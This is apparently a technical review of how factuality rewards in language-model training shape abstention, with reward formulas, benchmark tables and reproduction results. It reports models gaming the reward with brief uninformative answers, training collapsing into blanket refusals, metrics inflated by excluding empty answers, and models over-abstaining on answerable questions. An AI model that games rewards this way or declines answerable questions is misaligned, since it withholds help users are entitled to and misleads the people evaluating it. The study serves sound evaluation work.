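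Although the reward strongly favours short answers, it removed few correct claims. In theory, if the KL penalty is small, training produces roughly the answers the starting model would have given, minus those that fail. Suppose a model is equally likely to write 5 claims or 14. If each claim is 95% reliable, 61% of the answers that pass are the short ones. If each is 70% reliable, 96% are. The pressure to shorten is therefore strongest where the model's claims are least reliable, and most of Qwen3-8B's claims in biographies were wrong before training.

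The reward alone didn't keep answers detailed. In a test with a KL weight of 0.001, the model earned reward by giving brief, uninformative answers, and raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. The main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without losing quality on AlpacaEval, so a weight that works in one run may fail in another. The researchers also planned to stop training if the model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

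For short questions, the model can say less only by declining to answer. "I don't know" doesn't contradict anything, so it scores 1. After training, the model declined to answer 55.2% of questions in PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects, and 27.5% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The model's accuracy on the PopQA questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 71 to 27 and correct ones from about 20 to 18. On GPQA, wrong answers fell from 50 to 28 and correct ones from about 49 to 44. When told to guess, the model was as accurate as before on both sets, so it had not lost the ability to answer. Whether it is worth losing a few correct answers to avoid many wrong ones depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

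### Shorter answers that keep their content

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, built their own versions of the three-part and all-or-nothing rewards and scored both by F1@K on five sets of questions. On Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, neither changed the average by more than a point. On Qwen3-14B, they added one to two points, and on Llama-3.1-8B about 6.5. On Qwen3-8B's biographies, the all-or-nothing reward raised F1 only from 39.9 to 40.1, though F1 should have risen clearly if the reward had removed only wrong claims. The benefit seems to depend heavily on the model and the details of training.

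Methods that taught these models to abstain had much lower average scores, between 24 and 44, compared with 61 to 67 for the untrained models. Long answers usually contain some useful content, all of which is lost when a model refuses to answer.

Luo and colleagues taught Qwen3 models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base the final answer on the reliable steps. This made the models' answers 56% to 63% shorter while raising F1 by five to six points, so word count alone is a poor measure of detail.

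### A reproduction of five methods

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods and compared the results on the same questions. This table gives averages for 490 biographies. The last column counts a claim as supported only if a language model also judged it relevant.

| Method | What training favours | Claims | Supported | Supported and relevant | F1@20, relevant claims only |
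|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 27.6 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | Higher S ÷ T, using DPO | 23.5 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | F1@100 above the model's own average | 27.1 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, with credit for abstaining | 29.8 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 0.291 |
| Three-part reward, λ = 0 | S ÷ (1 + T) and preference | 25.4 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | Correct short answers, depending on what the model seems to know | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.036 |

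None of the methods was clearly better than no training. The three-part reward's small lead is statistically significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23. The choice of K can matter more than the choice of method. In another comparison, the same biographies from the untrained model scored 0.442 at K = 5 and 0.331 at K = 29.

FAITH is the extreme case of shortening, with biographies averaging 3 words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. It still had the highest precision before the relevance filter, 0.374 against 0.351. The reward was not the main cause of the short answers. They had already shrunk to 3 words during the first stage of training, when the model learned from short reference answers to factual questions, and reinforcement learning left them at that length.

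Average precision also depends on how answers with no claims are scored. On a second set of questions, Amatya and colleagues gave such answers a precision of 0, and FAITH averaged 0.101. Leaving them out would have raised its average to 0.781. A developer who monitors only precision could make a model that makes almost no claims look excellent by leaving those answers out.

These results don't show that the original methods fail. Amatya and colleagues trained with each method only once, and they adjusted a small set of added weights (a rank-32 LoRA adapter) instead of the whole model. For the three-part reward, they ran 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21 in the original paper, and the number of supported claims fell instead of rising, but a full run might have done better.

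FactAlign also did better in its original setting. On 190 questions, the released model made about as many claims as its starting model (45 and 46), but unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 and supported ones rose from 30.5 to 32.4. Training on F1@K should have this effect, though the gain is modest.

### Padding, the opposite shortcut

In the reproduction, about two fifths of biographies from every method except FAITH contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. This is probably an overestimate, because human annotators often disagreed with the language model's judgment that a claim was irrelevant. One answer contained a disclaimer of any knowledge about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, followed by a description of what garden designers do. It scored 0.93 on the precision term and zero on the preference term, but because μ was 0.1, the zero lowered its total score by at most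 0.1.

Amatya and colleagues show that the three-part reward rises with the number of irrelevant but supported claims. But their short training run did not make such padding more common in biographies. The untrained model averaged 1.4 of these claims per biography and the trained one 1.1. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that preference rates fell after longer training, which is better evidence that models learn to pad.

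Rewarding completeness alone can do more damage. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards based on rubrics, which are checklists of points an answer should cover. Models trained this way covered more points but also added unnecessary or false material, and on a set of medical questions their answers beat the starting model's only 10.6% of the time. Adding a precision reward, which requires each part of an answer to be both necessary and correct, made answers shorter with similar coverage and raised the win rate to 68.0%. On HealthBench, another medical test, the win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%.

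## Telling justified abstention from excess abstention

A faithfulness reward can make a model decline more questions. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, abstained more than twice as often after GRPO training with a KL penalty. The increase is a fault only if the model had enough evidence to answer the extra questions it declined. To find out, a developer has to decide what counts as enough evidence, label each test question as answerable or unanswerable by that standard, and count abstentions separately for each group.

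### Three standards of answerability

A model that answers from documents can also use what it learned in training. The passages may therefore be enough to answer a question on their own, enough only when combined with the model's own knowledge, or not enough even then. The footbridge passages from the first section give an example of each. According to them, the council closed the bridge on 3 March and on 10 March ordered parts that take twelve weeks to make and fit.

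| Question | Are the passages enough? | Are the passages and general knowledge enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the bridge closed? | Yes | Yes |
| Will it be closed over Easter? | No | Yes |
| What will the new hangers cost? | No | No |

Declining the first question is over-abstention, and declining the third is justified. Whether declining the second is justified depends on the application, because answering it requires knowing that Easter always falls between 22 March and 25 April. Developers of a tool for searching contracts may forbid outside knowledge, but a travel assistant that declined to answer about Easter would not be very useful.

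*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the strictest of these standards. A context is sufficient if it gives a plausible answer to the question, where "plausible" means an answer of the right kind, such as a location for a question about someone's birthplace. The test can be applied without knowing the correct answer, and a passage that gives a plausible but wrong answer still counts as sufficient.

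Under this definition, a model may combine facts from the passages but may not add connections that they lack. "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't say where Bob was born. Passages saying that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York would be enough. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient. This inference requires knowing where Marseille is, so even the strict standard allows some general knowledge, and a developer has to tell labellers how much.

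A language model can do most of the labelling of contexts as sufficient or insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Joren and colleagues then used it to label a sample of supposedly answerable questions from Musique, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. It labelled the context insufficient for 55.4% of them. A developer who trusted Musique's own labels could therefore count many justified abstentions as excess.

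The strict standard would also rule out many correct answers. The leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Memory explains only part of this, because the models still got many right after the researchers removed questions the models could answer without any passages. Incomplete passages can evidently help a model reach the right answer. But letting models answer freely also has a drawback, since they gave wrong answers more often than they abstained when the context was insufficient.

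### Safety refusals

Abstention is different from refusing a request that seems harmful. XSTest and OR-Bench test for over-refusal by measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. Their refusal rates can't be used to estimate abstention on questions about documents, because a model may refuse requests containing the word "kill" and still answer every question that its passages cover. Developers should therefore remove safety refusals from their results before calculating abstention rates.

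### Four rates from one table

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 questions, 75 of them answerable under the chosen standard.

| | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Abstention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 45 | 15 | 15 | 75 |
| Unanswerable | – | 10 | 15 | 25 |

These counts give four rates:

| Rate | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention rate | Share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains | 15 ÷ 25 = 60% |
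| Answerable attempt rate | Share of answerable questions that the model tries to answer | 60 ÷ 75 = 80% |
| Over-abstention rate | Share of answerable questions on which the model abstains | 15 ÷ 75 = 20% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | Share of attempted answerable questions that the model gets right | 45 ÷ 60 = 75% |

The answerable attempt rate and the over-abstention rate add up to 100%, so a developer needs to report only one. Some researchers also count attempts at unanswerable questions when they calculate accuracy on attempted questions. Here, that would lower the accuracy to 45 ÷ 70, or 64%.

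The overall abstention rate is a poor substitute for these figures. Half of this model's abstentions were excess, even though the number of questions it declined (30 of 100) was close to the number that were unanswerable (25).

Questions with several parts need a label for each part. If the footbridge passages contained the reason for the closure but nothing about repairs, the best response would give the reason and add that the passages don't include a reopening date. A single label would classify that response as either an answer or an abstention, although it answers one part of the question and abstains on the other.

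### Scores that improve when a model declines more

A model can raise its accuracy on attempted questions by declining more of them, without learning anything. Suppose the model in the example declines 20 more answerable questions, including 12 that it would have got wrong. It now attempts 40, and its accuracy on attempted questions rises from 75% to 92.5%. But it gives eight fewer correct answers, and its over-abstention rate rises from 20% to 47%.

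Amatya and colleagues found a milder case when they tested their retrained models on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models answer from memory. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 154 | 812 | 18.1% |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 21.5% |
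| Three-part reward | 52 | 534 | 414 | 8.9% |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 4.9% |

FLAME raised accuracy on attempted questions from 0.181 to 0.215, while overall accuracy fell from 0.034 to 0.032. The model gave 37 fewer wrong answers and two fewer correct ones. Many users would accept that exchange, but the higher accuracy on attempted questions doesn't mean the model knows more.

The last two rows suggest that most of the untrained model's abstentions were justified. The models in those rows started from the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and attempted far more questions, but each gave at most 18 more correct answers and at least 380 more wrong ones. Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so a developer who counted every abstention as excess would report an over-abstention rate of 81% for a model that couldn't answer most of the questions correctly. A more direct test is to make the model guess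 at the questions it declined and count how many it gets right.

The hallucination rate published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a similar weakness. It comes from AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models answer from memory, and measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions)

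In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. A model that declined every question would score 0%. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. With only about a billion parameters, it can't answer most of the questions correctly, so it must have declined most of them.

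The rate can also make a knowledgeable model look worse, because the formula leaves out correct answers. Suppose one model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 48. Its hallucination rate is 20%. Another model also gets 12 wrong, but it gets 80 right and declines only eight, so its rate is 60%. This may explain part of GPT-6.2 Astra's high rate, since only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly.

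Reading the hallucination rate alongside accuracy helps with both problems. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* counts the two separately in the company's overall index of model ability and gives accuracy twice the weight. A model that declined every question would get full marks for its hallucination rate but none for accuracy.

Comparing tools by their false answers alone can mislead in the same way. *Hallucination-Free?*, the study of legal research tools from the first section, counted incomplete answers separately, including refusals and answers that cited no authority for their claims. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each gave false or misgrounded answers about one time in six. But Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of the questions accurately, while more than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete.

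### When only the passages can help

Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, applied the strict standard by writing questions about fictional companies and products, which no model could answer from memory. They wrote 54 answerable questions in Japanese, then made 54 unanswerable ones by removing the documents that contained the answers. For six more questions, they edited the documents to contradict each other or to break off partway. On the contradictory ones, a model could either abstain or point out the conflict. They also ran the whole test in English translation. These are averages for four of the 15 models, over both languages:

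| Model | Over-abstention rate | Correct abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.8% | 82.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.1-8B both declined more than a fifth of the answerable questions, but Claude Sonnet 4 recognized nearly all the unanswerable ones, while Llama missed more than a quarter of them. GPT-5 recognized almost as many unanswerable questions as Claude Sonnet 4 and declined a quarter as many answerable ones.

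There are 54 answerable questions, so each one changes a model's rate in a given language by almost two points. Claude Sonnet 4 declined eight of them in Japanese and 20 in English. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is more useful for identifying kinds of error than for choosing a current model. Itai and colleagues point out that Claude models were also the most prone to over-refusal on OR-Bench, but agreement in one model family doesn't show that the two kinds of refusal generally occur together.

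Some excess abstentions had identifiable causes. Models often declined to answer when the researchers split a long table into pieces and shuffled them, even though the models had every piece. Smaller models also tended to decline or answer wrongly when the documents only implied the answer. In one case, the documents said that a company ranked second in 2025 after rising one place, but smaller models failed to work out that it had ranked third in 2024.

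### When the model's own knowledge also counts

In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) allowed models to use their own knowledge, so a model should decline only if neither the passages nor its memory can supply the answer. It's hard to prove that a model doesn't know something, so they used page dates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Their system searched the wiki for the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025. The 700 answerable questions came from those pages, and the 300 unanswerable ones came from pages created later, about new additions to the game.

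As a check, the researchers asked the unanswerable questions without retrieval. The best score, about 20%, came from a model whose stated knowledge cutoff was before any of the new pages existed, so they attributed the score to guesses based on the game's older rules. The test counts such guesses as errors even when they are right, because nothing available to the model shows that an old rule applies to a new item. For some applications, a clearly marked guess would be more useful than an abstention.

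One question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, but the older wiki lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained, responding that the context didn't contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, gave a fabricated answer of eight. Qwen3 32B answered zero, on the grounds that copper horse armor was not a recognized item.

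Thakur and colleagues classify Qwen's reply as a premise denial, not an abstention. An item missing from an old copy of the wiki may exist now. A player who owns the armor would spot the mistake, but a software agent acting on the reply might not.

They tested 27 models, 13 of them with reasoning both on and off, for 40 configurations. In the last column of this table, a model that judged its passages insufficient could request up to two more searches.

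| Average of 40 configurations | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention rate | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Premise denials, unanswerable questions | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Answerable attempt rate | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy, all answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single search improved all four figures. Further searches lowered the correct abstention rate by ten points and raised accuracy by less than one point. When asked about the Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after one search. After more searches, it found a page about the Magma Cube and answered as if the two were the same. The extra text may be part of the problem, since doubling the number of passages from a single search lowered the average correct abstention rate from 56.8% to 51.7% in 11 of the models.

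Reasoning made premise denial more common. Without retrieval, turning reasoning on lowered the correct abstention rate by an average of 14 points, and more than half of the lost abstentions became premise denials. With one search, the rate changed by an average of about one point. A developer who counted premise denials as abstentions would miss much of the 14-point drop.

With one search, correct abstention rates ranged from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next 80B to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off. But Gemini attempted only 78.7% of the answerable questions. It abstained when asked which animal frightens cave spiders, even though its first passage contained the answer, armadillos. Gemma 4 31B with reasoning off did much better on balance, with a correct abstention rate of 83.3% and an attempt rate of 95.7%, so a model can recognize gaps without abstaining on many answerable questions. The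 study included none of the strongest models of late 2026, which may do even better.

Even Gemma's remaining over-abstention may be partly justified. "Answerable" here means the wiki contains the answer, but the search returned the question's source passage only 91% of the time.

Whether an abstention is justified can depend on whether the model may use its own knowledge. In a smaller test, Thakur and colleagues gave six open models one passage per question and told them to answer only from it. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. When the prompt let them use their own knowledge, they declined only 5% to 19% of the answerable ones. For more than half of the answerable questions, the passage was not the one the question came from. Many of the abstentions on answerable questions were therefore justified under the passage-only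 instruction, even if the models knew the answers.

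## How the reward determines when a model abstains

Whether training makes a model abstain more or less often depends largely on how the reward scores correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. From these scores, a developer can calculate the probability of being correct above which answering scores higher, on average, than abstaining. Training can still make a model abstain when its chance of being correct is above this threshold, because learning to decline is easier than learning to answer hard questions.

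### The threshold

Let c be the reward for a correct answer, w the reward for a wrong one and a the reward for abstaining. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, then

expected reward for answering = p × c + (1 − p) × w

Answering earns more than abstaining if this is larger than a, which means that

p > (a − w) ÷ (c − w)

The last two columns of this table show the expected rewards when the model has a 60% chance of being right.

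| Reward design | Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Answering at 60% | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for correct answers only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Three-way reward | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Abstention scored as fully supported | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

If only correct answers earn credit, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring encourages models to guess. Wei, Yang and colleagues started from the same argument in *TruthRL* (2025). Their baseline was a binary reward that gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. This reward also favors any guess that has a chance of being right, because an abstention scores as badly as a mistake.

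KnowRL is one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues retrained. Its correctness reward is 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 1 for abstaining. Subtracting 1 from each gives 1, −2 and 0, which leaves the threshold for answering at 2/3. Compared with abstaining, a wrong answer therefore loses twice as much as a correct answer gains.

This also gives a simple way to choose a reward. A developer can set the reward to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, choose a threshold t, and set the reward for a wrong answer to −t ÷ (1 − t). That reward is −4 for a threshold of 80% and −19 for a threshold of 95%. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so a tool that checks drug doses needs a higher threshold than one that suggests films.

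The last row of the table applies to a faithfulness reward that gives refusals full marks, as the Langfuse sample code in the first section does. For such a reward, p is the expected share of the answer's sentences that the checker accepts. If each sentence has a 90% chance of passing, the expected reward is 0.9, while a refusal earns 1. Any answer with some risk of rejection therefore has a lower expected reward than a refusal, and only a KL penalty stops the model from refusing every question. If the checker sometimes rejects refusals, the threshold is lower, but a penalty for copying raises it because a refusal copies nothing.

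### How GRPO applies the threshold

GRPO uses the share of attempted answers in a group that are correct in place of p, which it doesn't measure directly. An abstention scores above the group's average exactly when that share is below the threshold.

Suppose a model trained with the three-way reward produces eight responses to a question: two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The average reward is (2 − 4) ÷ 8 = −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.5, each abstention +0.3 and each wrong answer −0.9. Training therefore makes abstaining somewhat more likely, but it reinforces the correct answers more strongly. With four correct answers and two wrong ones, each abstention would get −0.3 instead.

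Under the binary reward, abstentions and wrong answers always receive the same advantage. Both become less likely if a group contains at least one correct answer, and nothing changes if it contains none. Wei and colleagues found that the binary reward quickly reduced Llama-3.1-8B's abstentions to almost nothing. With the three-way reward, the model kept abstaining. It abstained more over time on questions where its only other responses were wrong, and less on questions where at least one response was correct.

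### Why training can overshoot

The threshold compares abstaining with the answers a model can give now, and a model in training may still answer poorly from difficult passages. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) describe why this favours abstention. They trained a system in which a searcher collects passages and a generator either answers from them or abstains. The generator gets a reward of 1 if it answers correctly when the passages are sufficient or abstains when they are insufficient, and 0 otherwise.

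To earn the point for abstaining, the generator only has to recognize that something is missing. To earn the point for answering, it has to recognize that the passages are sufficient and then also find the right answer. Let s be the chance that the passages are sufficient, and p the chance that the generator answers correctly when they are. Answering then earns s × p on average and abstaining earns 1 − s, so answering is better only if

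s > 1 ÷ (1 + p)

A generator that is right 90% of the time should answer when its passages are more than about 53% likely to be sufficient, while one that is right 25% of the time should answer only when they are more than 80% likely to be. Early in training, a weak generator can therefore maximize its reward by declining many questions that its passages do answer. But it then gets less practice at answering them, so its accuracy on such questions may stay low.

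GRPO can also make such a mistake hard to undo. If all eight responses to a question are abstentions, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. When a model abstains 90% of the time, this happens in 43% of groups, and at 99% it happens in 92%. A developer can watch for this by tracking the share of groups that contain only abstentions, which should be high for unanswerable questions and low for answerable ones.

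### Trust-Align on a new test

The clearest evidence of excess abstention after training comes from Trust-Align, a 2025 method that uses preference training to make models answer only from retrieved documents and otherwise abstain. Thakur and colleagues tested two Trust-Align models and the Qwen2.5 models they were made from on their Minecraft questions, giving each model five passages per question. The attempt rates before Trust-Align training are calculated from the other published figures.

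| | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention rate | 35.7% | 89.3% | 57.0% | 89.7% |
| Answerable attempt rate | about 98% | 43.6% | about 96% | 42.7% |
| Accuracy, all answerable questions | 49.1% | 22.7% | 57.9% | 24.5% |
| Accuracy, attempted questions | 50.3% | 52.2% | 60.5% | 57.4% |

Accuracy fell by more than half in both models, almost entirely because they declined to answer questions. On the questions they attempted, they were about as accurate as before.

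That last comparison slightly favors the trained models, because they attempted an easier selection of questions. The untrained 3B model scored 43.2% on the questions that its trained version declined, so it must have scored about 57% on the rest, compared with 52.2% for the trained version. For the 7B model, the equivalent figures are 65% and 57.4%. The trained models did tend to decline harder questions, but training seems to have made them a little worse at the questions they attempted.

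Part of the drop occurs because Trust-Align trains models to abstain unless the documents state the answer, while this test also accepts answers from memory. Some of the abstentions that the test counts as errors are therefore what the training intended. But this mismatch can't explain most of them. The search returned the passage containing the answer for 91% of the answerable questions, and the 3B model declined 56% of all answerable questions, so it must have declined at least 47% of them despite having the relevant passage. The prompt may also have contributed, because the researchers used their own instead of the one from Trust-Align's training.

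How bad this is depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than declining. The untrained 3B model scored 43% on the questions that the trained one declined, so under the three-way reward, declining them all would be slightly better than attempting them all. The untrained 7B model scored 52%, so declining would be slightly worse. A model that answered the half it knew and declined the rest could have done much better than with either strategy.

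### KnowRL's collapse into refusals

KnowRL begins with a supervised stage, in which the model imitates prepared examples, and then uses GRPO. Its developers argued that the supervised stage keeps training stable. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced the method, every run that skipped this stage collapsed into refusals, as did every run that used the learning rate in the released code. A run with the supervised stage and 150 steps of GRPO ended with a refusal rate of 0.2%.

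The threshold helps to explain the collapse. KnowRL favours answering over refusing only when the model is right more than two thirds of the time, and a small model answering obscure questions from memory rarely is. In the run that avoided collapse, the total reward settled at about −0.64. A model that refused every question would have earned +1 from the correctness term alone. KnowRL also scores format and the facts in the model's reasoning, but unless those terms lowered a refusing model's score by more than about 1.6 points, refusing every question would have scored higher. The supervised stage started the model far from constant refusal but didn't remove the incentive to move towards it.

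In a collapsed run, the model wrongly refuses questions it could answer correctly, though many of its other refusals may be justified because it would have got the answer wrong. KnowRL's released model abstains on most SimpleQA questions. Its score on that benchmark rose from 2.0% to 5.7% in the reproduction, but Amatya and colleagues attribute the rise to a metric that leaves out refusals.

### A high refusal rate is not enough

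Some high refusal rates are not evidence of excess abstention. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) trained three models that answer questions about images. Before training, the models refused 14% to 35% of 900 test questions. After training with ORPO, a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers, they refused 84% to 94%. Only one of the three models refused more than 80% after training with DPO, and none did after training with a third method, SimPO.

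All 900 questions were unanswerable from the image, so these refusals were correct. The researchers also asked each model to describe 176 images, and none of the trained models refused. This rules out blanket refusal, but describing an image is much easier than reading a blurred sign or counting people who are partly hidden, so a model could pass this check and still decline too many difficult questions.

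The refusal rates also don't show that some responses combined refusal language with an attempt to answer. One ORPO-trained model did this in a third of its responses to one version of the prompt. A program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot determine" would count many of these as abstentions, although the user still receives an unsupported answer.

### Training that makes models abstain less

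Much of the training that current models receive discourages abstention. When developers train a model on mathematics or code, a program checks the result and an abstention usually earns nothing, in which case the threshold for answering is 0.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with 20 sets of questions, including over 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. For example, a model can't say how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. The researchers tested the versions of Tülu 3 released after each stage of training. Supervised training and then DPO made the model abstain correctly more often on most kinds of question. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, made it abstain less.

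They also compared two models trained for long reasoning with the ordinary models they came from. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell by an average of 24%, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had raised accuracy. The researchers had made some of the mathematics questions unanswerable by removing the information before the final question, and the reasoning models often invented what was missing. Giving one of the models up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning instead of 512 improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Its written reasoning often included doubts that its final answer left out.

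The Tülu 3 result is the more direct evidence about rewards, because the two reasoning models were trained on examples of written reasoning and could have picked up the habit of always answering from those examples. The study is also limited to models from 2024 and early 2025. Still, a developer who adds a faithfulness reward to a model trained this way may be starting with a model that abstains too little, so some of the increase in abstention that follows could be a correction.

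GRPO also can't teach abstention to a model that never abstains. FAITH, another method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, shows a similar problem with a different algorithm. It estimates whether the model knows the answer to each question and gives rewards from −2 to +2 that depend on this estimate, including credit for appropriate refusals. In the reproduction, the model never refused, probably because supervised training on short answers had left too few refusals to reinforce.

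### The three-way reward

Wei and colleagues trained two models with the three-way reward and compared the results with those from the binary reward. The averages below cover four sets of questions, which the models answered with access to retrieved passages. The abstention rate is the share of questions answered neither correctly nor incorrectly.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
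|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| | Binary reward | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| | Three-way reward | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The three-way reward cut wrong answers by about two thirds in both models. Llama gave more correct answers than before training, while Qwen gave one point fewer. Without passages, wrong answers fell by 61% for Llama and 79% for Qwen, and correct answers fell by one point and four points, respectively.

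The binary reward trained the models to attempt nearly everything, so its results give a better idea of what they could have answered. With passages, the three-way reward gave eight to ten points fewer correct answers than the binary one and 29 to 36 points fewer wrong ones, which is between three and four wrong answers avoided for each correct answer lost. The three-way reward therefore gives up some correct answers to avoid wrong ones, at a rate many developers would accept.

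The losses were largest on MuSiQue's multi-fact questions. With passages, Llama's correct answers fell from 26.1% under the binary reward to 15.0%, and its wrong answers fell from 73.7% to 15.9%. Llama was right about a quarter of the time under the binary reward, well below the threshold of one half, so the new reward favours most of these abstentions. A developer who wants the model to keep trying such questions needs a smaller penalty for mistakes, such as −0.25, which lowers the threshold to 20%.

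The three-way reward also did better than teaching abstention by imitation. In a method called R-Tuning, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if none was correct, and trained the model to reproduce the references. When given passages, Llama gave 40.1% correct and 48.8% wrong answers after R-Tuning, both worse than with the three-way reward. Qwen gave about as many correct answers under both methods, but more than twice as many wrong ones after R-Tuning.

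Wei and colleagues also explored a reward that depends on what the model knew before training. If none of the 256 sampled answers to a question was correct, the question is labeled unknown, and abstaining earns +1 while any other response earns −1. The model therefore does best to abstain on these questions, however confident it is. But the labels could become outdated if the model later learns some of the answers, because it would still lose a point for answering correctly.

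### Labelling unanswerable questions

The three-way reward doesn't distinguish between a question that has no answer and one that the model can't answer. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, use a different reward for each. Most of their training questions are mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable, for instance because a condition is missing. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards are:

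- On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1.
- On an unanswerable question, an abstention earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also explains correctly what is missing. An attempted answer earns 0.

When it is unclear whether a problem is answerable, whether abstaining has the higher expected reward depends on the probability that the problem is unanswerable. Suppose the model would solve an answerable problem half the time and would correctly explain the missing condition in an unanswerable one. Without a penalty for abstaining on answerable problems, abstaining is better once that probability exceeds one third. The threshold rises to one half with a penalty of 0.5 and to three fifths with a penalty of 1.

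Liang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B with each penalty and tested them on about 2,900 questions. The last column gives the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained and correctly explained why.

| Version | Accuracy, answerable | Over-abstention | Correct abstention | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
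| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Penalty of 1 (final version) | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Final version without its supervised stage | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Final version without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Without the penalty, over-abstention almost doubled. With the full penalty, over-abstention was only 1.6 points above the untrained model's level, while correct abstention rose by 59 points.

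The version without a supervised stage did best on the two kinds of error together. It abstained on fewer answerable questions than the untrained model and on far more unanswerable ones, so it reduced both errors instead of trading one for the other. But it rarely explained correctly what was missing. KnowRL collapsed without its supervised stage, but it gives a point for every abstention, while this reward subtracts one for abstaining on an answerable question. That difference may be why this model didn't collapse, although the two experiments also used different questions.

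The last row shows the trade-off in teaching a model to abstain. The model trained without unanswerable questions had accuracy ten points higher than the final version's and almost never over-abstained, but it tried to answer more than 95% of the unanswerable questions.

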